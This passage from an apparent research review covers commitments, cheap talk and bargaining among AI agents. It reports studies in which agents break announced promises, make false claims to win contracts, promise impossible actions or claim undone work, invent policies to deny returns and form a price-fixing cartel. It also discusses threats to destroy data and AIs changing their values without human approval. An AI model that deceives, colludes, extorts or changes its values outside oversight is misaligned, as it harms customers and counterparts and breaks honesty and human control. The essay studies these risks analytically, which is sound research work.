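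Other groups did not become more honest. GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma and Llama agents in the El Farol Bar broke at least 90% of their announcements in every round. Among GPT agents in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the share of broken announcements rose from 10% to 33%. Seeing others break their word is therefore not enough to make announcements reliable, even when the same agents meet repeatedly and keep notes on whom to trust.

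### When different models meet

Some of the largest payoff gaps appeared when Shi and colleagues put different models in the same group. These are the average payoffs in the Diner's Dilemma when one agent running a different model from the others announced first.

| One agent | Four others | The one agent earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
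| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. The lone Llama agent did worse when it announced last, averaging 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat it as non-binding. If so, a firm that combined agents from different developers could lose money even if none of them malfunctioned.

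The evidence for this explanation is mixed. A lone Llama agent's orders matched GPT agents' announcements 52% of the time, while the GPT agents' orders matched the Llama agent's announcements 43% of the time, which fits the explanation. With Claude agents in place of GPT agents, the figures were 55% and 80%, which doesn't fit. Llama agents also went against nearly all of their own announcements when they played among themselves, so they didn't treat those announcements as binding.

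A simpler explanation may be that Llama was more willing to order the cheap dish. If everyone else always ordered the expensive one, the payoffs in the table's first two rows imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT agents and 52% with Claude agents. An agent that cooperates with defectors loses money however it reads their messages. But neither explanation predicts the result when two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, in which the Llama agents earned 2.85 more than the GPT agents.

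The gaps also depend on the game. In Weakest Link, where a player who shows restraint doesn't directly give money to another, the gaps never exceeded 0.4. Predicting how a mixed group will behave on a task therefore requires testing that group on that task. Shi and colleagues say their figures are not estimates for deployed systems.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

The announcements in these experiments were not binding, so breaking them was often rational. The results therefore don't show that binding commitments between language models would fail. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the rules give agents a reason to cooperate.

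The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They played four social dilemmas, games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player has a reason not to. In a single round with no further rules, all the newer models defected almost every time, while GPT-4o, released in 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

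In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. They use this game to show how each of the four arrangements works.

With **repetition**, the same two players can play more rounds, so each can punish the other's defection later, as the followers in the previous section punished an agent that broke its word. The researchers set the chance of another round at 80%. If each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, cooperating yields 10 in total and defecting yields 7.

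Under **Reputation**, each player meets a new partner every round and sees that partner's record. In a fuller version, players also see the records of the partner's earlier partners, which can show whether a defection was a justified punishment.

**A mediator** is a trusted third party that follows a public rule to play for anyone who delegates to it. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, because it gets a player 2 instead of 1 if the other player delegates and makes no difference if the other doesn't. The rule is a conditional commitment, like the programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves, but the players don't have to read each other's code.

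**A payment contract** changes the payoffs. Suppose both players accept that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 1.5. If the other player cooperates, a player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If the other player defects, it gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore the better choice in both cases.

Each agent designed and proposed a mediator or contract, and the group voted on which to use. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what players earn if all defect and 100% is what they earn if all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulation of a population in which better-scoring models became more common.

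| Arrangement | All models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Payment contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain cooperation among rational players, so the theory alone doesn't explain these differences. Ease of use seems to matter. An agent doesn't have to predict the other player's choice when a contract makes cooperation best whatever that player does. Mediators did less well mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, and the difference disappeared once stronger models had spread.

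Reputation did worst because the models made poor use of the records. They were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good record did little to help an agent. Giving the models more history made the results worse. These results are a problem for proposals to rely on reputation between AI agents, at least until models get better at judging records.

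The agents mostly cited their own payoffs as reasons for their choices, even when they cooperated. If those reasons are accurate, contracts and mediators worked by making cooperation profitable rather than by making agents more honest. That would be encouraging, because agents wouldn't need good character to be reliable partners. But the experiment's software enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost, which courts and smart contracts can't do.

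Contracts didn't benefit every model equally. The Gemini version without reasoning averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 56%. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes too generous. An agent can therefore lose out by agreeing to a binding contract, even when the contract helps the group.

### When a leader's commitment is enough

Tewolde and colleagues say that neither cheap talk nor a Stackelberg leader's commitment can resolve these dilemmas, because defecting is still the dominant choice. This is true of the prisoner's dilemma if the leader can commit only to an action or a lottery over actions. A leader that committed to cooperating would earn 0, because the follower would defect.

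The claim is wrong for their trust game. Player 1 decides whether to invest more money with player 2, whose business multiplies it by four, and player 2 decides whether to share the returns. If neither can commit, player 2 keeps the returns, player 1 holds back, and each ends up with 4. If player 2 first commits to sharing, player 1 gets 10 by investing and 6 by holding back, so it invests and both end up with 10. A firm whose agent handles other people's money could therefore gain from a simple one-sided commitment, without a mediator or a contract that binds the other side.

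### Promises outside these games

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these experiments, so the rates may have changed. Later research has mostly looked at related questions.

Cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody, can make language-model agents more predictable, which is useful to anyone who has to respond to them. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small open models in repeated games, with and without a short message before each round. Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Mutual cooperation and average payoffs also rose with messages. Much of the effect came from two models that had been switching back and forth almost every round. The study measured whether agents stuck to an action, not whether they did what they had promised.

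An agent may also promise something it can't do. A chatbot might say it will send a reminder tomorrow, although it can't run again until the user writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 293 requests. When four small open models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9% of their replies contained an impossible promise or a false claim to have already done the task. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure was 4.4%, though the same model also acted as the judge. Telling the small models what they couldn't do nearly halved their failures. But even with the right tool, every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised to do the task and never used the tool. Checking whether an agent has set up the promised action is therefore more reliable than trusting its reply.

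An agent may intend to keep a promise but drop it too easily. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) examines group chats, where the person who received the promise, but not a bystander, should be able to release the agent from it. Larger models and those that reason before answering dropped promises when anyone directly told them to, while smaller ones kept promises even after the right person had released them. Others have little reason to rely on an agent's commitment if a rival can cancel it with one message.

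Evidence from real deployments is scarce. *Chinese AI agents are learning the same bad habits*, a Digital Trends article about a Reuters investigation, notes that most reported incidents of agent misbehavior happened in contained tests. In one test, agents competing for customer contracts made at least one false claim in 84% to 88% of sessions, and they lied more after learning from earlier rounds.

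Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes a simulation closer to ordinary business. At Harvard Business School, Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung had 20 models run vending machines for a simulated year with instructions to maximise profit. Some agents invented company policies to avoid processing returns. In one shared market, three agents formed a cartel to fix prices. It collapsed when one of them found another undercutting the agreed price. Customers would have been worse off if the agents had kept their agreement. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could also support such collusion, and a payment contract that fined any member for cutting its price might have preserved the cartel.

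## When several parties commit at once

Mediators and payment contracts bind agents to a plan they have all accepted. An agent that binds itself alone may find that another agent has committed to something incompatible. In the quantity duopoly, for example, two firms that both insist on leading sell 6 units each and earn nothing. The losses are far greater when a clash destroys something, as a war does.

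### A game of chicken

Suppose two AI agents are negotiating over a resource, and each can either insist on the larger share or yield.

| | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Agent 1 insists** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

Game theorists call this game chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. It has one Nash equilibrium in which only agent 1 insists and another in which only agent 2 does. Each agent prefers the one in which it insists, and the payoffs give no reason to pick one equilibrium over the other.

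If agent 1 commits to insisting and agent 2 sees this, agent 2 yields, because yielding gives it 1 and insisting gives it −10. Agent 1 then gets 3, so each agent has an incentive to commit first and let the other see it.

If neither agent can observe the other, there is a third equilibrium, in which both randomise. Against an agent that insists with probability $q$, insisting earns $3 - 13q$ on average and yielding earns $2 - q$. The two payoffs are equal when $q$ is 1/12. On average, the agents then collide once in 144 plays and each earns 1.92. But if both commit to insisting before seeing the other's commitment, they are certain to collide.

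An agent that understands this may still commit. Suppose agent 1 thinks there is a chance $c$ that agent 2 has already committed unseen. Committing now earns agent 1 an average of $3 - 13c$. If waiting would lead to the randomised equilibrium, committing is worthwhile only when $c$ is below 9%. But if agent 1 expects agent 2 to commit soon anyway, waiting earns it only 1, so it will accept a higher risk of a collision and commit at any $c$ up to 15%. The same reasoning applies to agent 2.

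### Why agents might commit in ignorance

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could get caught in a race to commit first. The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and will give in to any credible threat, whatever its history. Concern for reputation usually restrains them, since an agent that gives in once invites more threats. But when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do. Each agent gains by committing sooner, even though the group would benefit if its members learned more before committing.

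Which agent commits "first" depends on what each knows about the other when it decides, not on clock time. Suppose agent 2 works out, perhaps from agent 1's code, that agent 1 is going to commit to insisting. Agent 2's best response is to yield, even though agent 1 has done nothing yet. Agent 2 could have avoided this by committing before it thought about agent 1. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows little about the other, and the race to commit can start without the agents communicating.

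An agent could also make many commitments at once by becoming "updateless", which means following the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Kokotajlo sees strong incentives to do this early. But no real agent can foresee everything such a policy implies, so it may bind itself to something it would have rejected after more thought.

Even agents that only want to defend themselves can end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than its Nash bargaining share as bullying, where the Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

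Suppose systems A and B are dividing 100 units, and A can use all of them but B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, two thirds of the most each could use. If each has committed to the solution that favours it, A to Kalai–Smorodinsky and B to Nash, they demand about 117 units in total, and each must punish the other as a bully.

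People rarely make devastating threats, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might. They could bind themselves by altering their own code, others could verify this more easily, and some systems would be hard to retaliate against. The first two reasons are weakened because an agent's owner can publish one program and run another. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome and is unsure how big the problem is. He shows that the incentive exists but doesn't estimate how often agents would act on it.

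Hammond and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the power to commit makes both cooperation and extortion credible, and that it can leave people without recourse. The earlier example of a program that threatens to destroy a firm's data shows the second danger. If the program is bound to its threat, it will destroy the data even if the firm can't pay or the program's owner has picked the wrong target, and nobody can call it off.

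### Leaving commitments open to revision

An agent could avoid collisions by committing to insist unless the other side has firmly committed to insisting too. Suppose that an agent with a revisable commitment backs down whether the other agent's commitment is revisable or firm.

| | Agent 2's commitment is revisable | Agent 2's commitment is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's commitment is revisable** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
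| **Agent 1's commitment is firm** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

The payoffs are the same as before, so the agents are now playing chicken over whose commitment will be firm. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* makes this point with two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each could promise to lower its demand if the two demands turned out to be incompatible, but if others know that an agent will back down, they have a reason to demand more.

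Programs that can read each other have the same difficulty. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their users. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0. Suppose each user expects the other to submit a program that insists on the other's preferred slot but gives in to any program that never gives in. Each user's best reply is then a program that never gives in. Both users submit one, so the assistants choose different slots and both users get 0.

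Each user has made the best choice given a mistaken belief. In the prisoner's dilemma, conditional programs work because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In this case, each side prefers a different good outcome, and reading the other's program doesn't help if both sides have already submitted their own.

Revisable commitments still reduce the damage from mistakes, since one flexible side is enough to prevent a collision. A shared register could prevent collisions entirely if it accepted commitments one at a time and rejected any that clashed with an earlier one. Agents might still race to register, but the slower one would get 1 instead of −10. This would work only if no agent could commit outside the register, and agents that expected to win by surprise would have no reason to accept that restriction.

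### Refusing to reward threats

A bully gains nothing from threatening somebody who never gives in. Suppose both agents in the game of chicken would yield if neither made a commitment. Agent 1 is considering whether to commit to insisting, and believes agent 2 would refuse to yield with probability $\rho$. Committing earns agent 1 an average of $3 - 13\rho$, which is less than the 2 it gets when both yield if $\rho$ is above 1/13. A reputation for refusing more than one time in thirteen is therefore enough to deter a bully that maximizes its average payoff.

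But refusing an agent that has already committed leaves Agent 2 much worse off. Agent 2 gains 1 whenever its policy deters a bully, because it gets 2 instead of 1. It loses 11 whenever it meets an agent it could not have deterred, because it gets −10 instead of 1. Always refusing therefore benefits Agent 2 on average only if deterrable bullies outnumber the agents it cannot deter by more than eleven to one.

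Agent 2 does much better by refusing at random just over one time in thirteen. This still deters any agent that calculates its expected payoff, and it reduces the average loss against an agent that has already committed from 11 to about 0.85. The same approach also helps in disputes about fairness. If A demands 67 units and B thinks 50 would be fair, B can accept slightly less than 75% of the time. A then averages slightly less than 50, so it gains nothing by demanding more than B thinks fair, and most deals still go through.

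All this assumes that the bully knows about the policy before it commits. If it doesn't, a refusal can't deter it and causes a collision. A commitment to refuse is also most useful when an agent makes it early, so the race can continue, with each side hurrying to adopt its defences.

### Rewarding others for looking

If agents commit before learning about each other because knowledge would weaken their position, an agent could choose a policy that others benefit from understanding. In the game of chicken, it might yield to any agent that also yields and whose policy it can read, and insist just over one time in thirteen against all others. The most another agent can get against this policy is 2, which it gets by being readable and yielding, so it gains nothing by committing before it studies the policy.

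This removes much of the incentive that Kokotajlo describes, but only for agents that look before committing. It also requires both sides to agree on what counts as good treatment, which A and B did not. Transparency can also help aggressive agents. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that if AIs can verify each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments may become more credible and so more attractive.

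### Whether very capable agents would solve the problem

The April 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that superintelligent AI (ASI) would not need to rush to commit. An agent can think for as long as it likes if it doesn't look at the other side's commitment, or simulate the other side, before making its own commitment. Intelligent agents would then choose demands that are nearly compatible, and punishments that grow with how much the demands overlap.

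In the essay's example, two agents divide a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share it was willing to leave, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of its demand. If both demand $d$ percent, where $d$ is at least 50, the final share $x$ of each satisfies

$$x = (100 - d) - \tfrac{1}{2}(d - x), \quad \text{so} \quad x = 200 - 3d.$$

| Each agent demands | Each ends up with | Share of the pie destroyed |
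|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 66.7% | 0% | 100% |

A small misjudgement therefore does little damage, but two agents that each demanded 60% would destroy most of what they were bargaining over. The extra punishment is meant to deter an agent from demanding 70% in the hope that the other has asked for only 30%. Without it, the agent would lose nothing if it was wrong.

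Within days, the essay's author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent seems to lose nothing by adding an exception for any opponent that committed to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. The exception can't have encouraged such an opponent, so the agent may as well give in and avoid a fight. But if agents generally reason this way, those that make extreme demands without thinking about how others will respond win, and the race starts again.

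The argument also depends on agents being wise before they commit. Kokotajlo replies to a similar objection that the pressure to commit early applies while agents are still learning. People may also build commitments into early AI systems, and more capable successors might be bound by them. Greater intelligence would help an agent predict what the other side considers fair, but it wouldn't by itself give A and B a reason to prefer the same standard.

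### Bargaining over a harmless substitute

If parties can't be sure of avoiding a clash, they can try to make it less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert and each appoint a delegate. A delegate can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. If only one country has an army, it gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets −5, so each delegate raises an army regardless of what it expects the other to do. The countries then go to war if both delegates demand the desert.

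The countries could instead tell both delegates never to arm and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were a war.

| What the delegates do | Countries' payoffs with armies | Payoffs the delegates use without armies | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only one demands | 2 for it, 0 for the other | 2 for it, 0 for the other | 2 for it, 0 for the other |
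| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands and clash just as often. In a clash, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. In the equilibrium where both delegates randomise, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash on average once in 16 plays. The new instructions therefore raise each country's average payoff in that equilibrium from 0.75 to 1.

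Each country's instruction must take effect only if the other gives a matching one. Otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that programs can enforce this condition by checking whether they are identical.

The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and a safe one does this however the delegates would have played the original game. (The formal definition also allows the payoffs to stay the same.) Write $\Gamma$ for the original game, $\Gamma^s$ for the one the delegates play instead, and $\Pi$ for the outcome they reach in each. Then $\Gamma^s$ is a safe Pareto improvement on $\Gamma$ if, with certainty,

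$$u_i(\Pi(\Gamma^s)) \ge u_i(\Pi(\Gamma)) \quad \text{for every party } i,$$

where $u_i$ is the party's real payoff, not the one its delegate uses.

An ordinary compromise doesn't have this property. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of two players in a game of chicken who each expect the other to yield. With the payoffs above, each player expects 3, so tossing a coin to decide who insists, which is worth 2 on average, looks like a loss to both. They might also claim to expect 3 when they don't. A safe Pareto improvement avoids a dispute over expectations because neither side has to say what it expects. For the same reason, it doesn't make an unequal bargain fairer, and a country that would have taken the desert unopposed still takes it.

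### Surrogate goals

One party can use a similar idea to protect itself from extortion. It gives its agent an extra goal that the party itself doesn't care about, hoping that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will threaten that goal instead of something the party does care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goal" in 2017.

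Suppose the firm's agent refuses 20% of demands from the program that threatens to destroy the firm's data. The firm pays 5 in four cases out of five and loses data worth 10 in the fifth, so it loses 6 on average. The extorter gains 3.8 on average, since destroying the data costs it 1. Now suppose the agent treats the deletion of a worthless file as equally bad, and deleting that file costs the extorter only 0.9. The extorter gains slightly more by threatening the file, 3.82 on average. The firm still pays as often, but its average loss falls to 4.

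The agent must give in to threats against the file exactly as often as it gave in to threats against the data. If it gave in less often, the extorter would go back to threatening the data, and if it gave in more often, the firm would pay more. A surrogate goal therefore doesn't stop extortion and even makes it more profitable, though only slightly if the file is only slightly cheaper to attack than the data.

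### How delegates would have to play

Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions about the delegates:

- Delegates never choose an action that another action beats whatever the other side does, and removing such actions from the game doesn't affect how they play.
- If two games contain no such actions and differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs, delegates play them in the same way.

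Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the assumptions are consistent by imagining delegates who look up each game in a book that lists games by structure alone. They set aside the labels and context that often help real negotiators settle on one of several equilibria.

The same doubt applies to language models. In the development race described earlier, a single line about personality drastically changed models' choices. A model told to treat an unarmed clash as a war might make bolder demands because nobody will actually be hurt. A party planning to use a model as its delegate would need to test whether it acts the same way in an unarmed clash as in a war.

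Sauerberg and Oesterheld rely less on pretence, because their delegates play for real stakes. In their example, two parties get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if neither does. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. One party can also concede everything, which gives the other 8, but it would never choose this by itself. By committing to use that option in some cases and to pay each other compensation, the parties can turn every payoff $v$ into $0.5v + 2.5$. The payoffs of −9, 1, 3 and 5 become −2, 3, 4 and 5, so no outcome gets worse for either party and the structure of the game stays the same. However, when both delegates dare, the parties must let a real clash happen five times in twelve, because the result must be worth −2 to each on average.

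Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common in randomly generated games. If the parties can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the delegates' choices, such an improvement exists in almost any game where the total payoff can vary. But then the outsider must be trustworthy too.

### When each party would agree to one

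A party may not want to adopt a change alone, even if everyone would benefit from all adopting it. DiGiovanni describes three worries: others who adopt the change might bargain harder, those who refuse it might bargain harder against adopters, and the parties might insist on different improvements.

DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that renegotiate. Each party keeps the bargaining program it would have used anyway and adds a rule. If the two programs clash and both have this rule, each proposes an outcome better for both sides, and they switch to it if the proposals match. In the meeting example, two programs that would have missed each other could both propose slot 3, so each user gets 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that a party never expects to lose by adding this rule if it is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The rule changes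 nothing against a program that doesn't renegotiate, and it can only improve the outcome against one that does.

The proposals may not match, though. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a second harmless substitute under which one country peacefully takes the desert whenever both demand it. That country would prefer this version, and the other would prefer the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party could accept whichever improvement the other side wants, since both versions prevent war.

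DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a more cautious answer. Each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and the set depends on the other side's program. Write $E$ for the efficient outcomes, meaning those that can't be improved for one party without hurting another. Each party then has a floor of

$$\min_{a \in E} u_i(a),$$

the least it gets in any efficient outcome. Under some further assumptions about beliefs, no party expects to lose by accepting fallbacks that bring both sides up to their floors but give the other side nothing beyond that. If both do so, both get at least their floors. In the game of chicken the floor is 1, so a collision would leave neither agent worse off than if it had yielded.

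The fallback creates a new problem if agents anticipate it when choosing their demands. Suppose a collision now gives each agent 1. An agent that insists gets 3 if the other yields and 1 if the other insists, while an agent that yields gets 2 or 1 in the same two cases. Both agents therefore insist, and each gets 1, less than the 1.92 they averaged when a collision gave each of them −10. If one of them then meets an agent that insists and won't renegotiate, it still gets −10.

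DiGiovanni discusses two conditions meant to prevent this. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not take part. The agents in the last example meet the first condition, because they choose their demands without seeing each other's programs. They violate the second, because an agent that expected no fallback would insist only one time in twelve. The example is a good reason to want the second condition, though DiGiovanni leaves open whether it is necessary.

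The proofs also assume that the parties commit independently and can verify exactly how each other's programs would respond in other circumstances. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores a weaker requirement, in which others can verify commitments only afterwards. DiGiovanni adds that the 2024 algorithm needs repair because it offers its fallback unconditionally, so the other side has little to lose by demanding more. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but DiGiovanni had not yet confirmed this formally.

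### How early choices could rule out these improvements

DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wants to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. The group expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that people or early AIs could make this impossible by accident. For example, an AI might commit to punishing anyone who won't meet its demands, without allowing a harmless substitute for the punishment.

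The order of decisions may matter too. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before choosing its demands has a reason to keep them moderate, because it already cares what happens to the surrogate. An agent that chooses its demands first, knowing it will later switch to a surrogate it doesn't yet care about, lacks that reason and may demand too much. Its counterparts may foresee this and refuse to take part.

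Even a sensible safety rule could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never make it. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of the AI acting against its developers' intentions.

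That seems optimistic. An AI could wrongly conclude that nobody was available, or that a harmful change to its values was a surrogate goal, and nobody would be there to correct it. Developers could avoid this by choosing and testing a surrogate goal before deployment, while they can still reverse the decision.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives. Its evidence so far is anecdotal, but its researchers have found models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material, although they can help with some tasks. This gives developers reason not to rely on today's models to consider the alternatives before making irreversible bargaining commitments.
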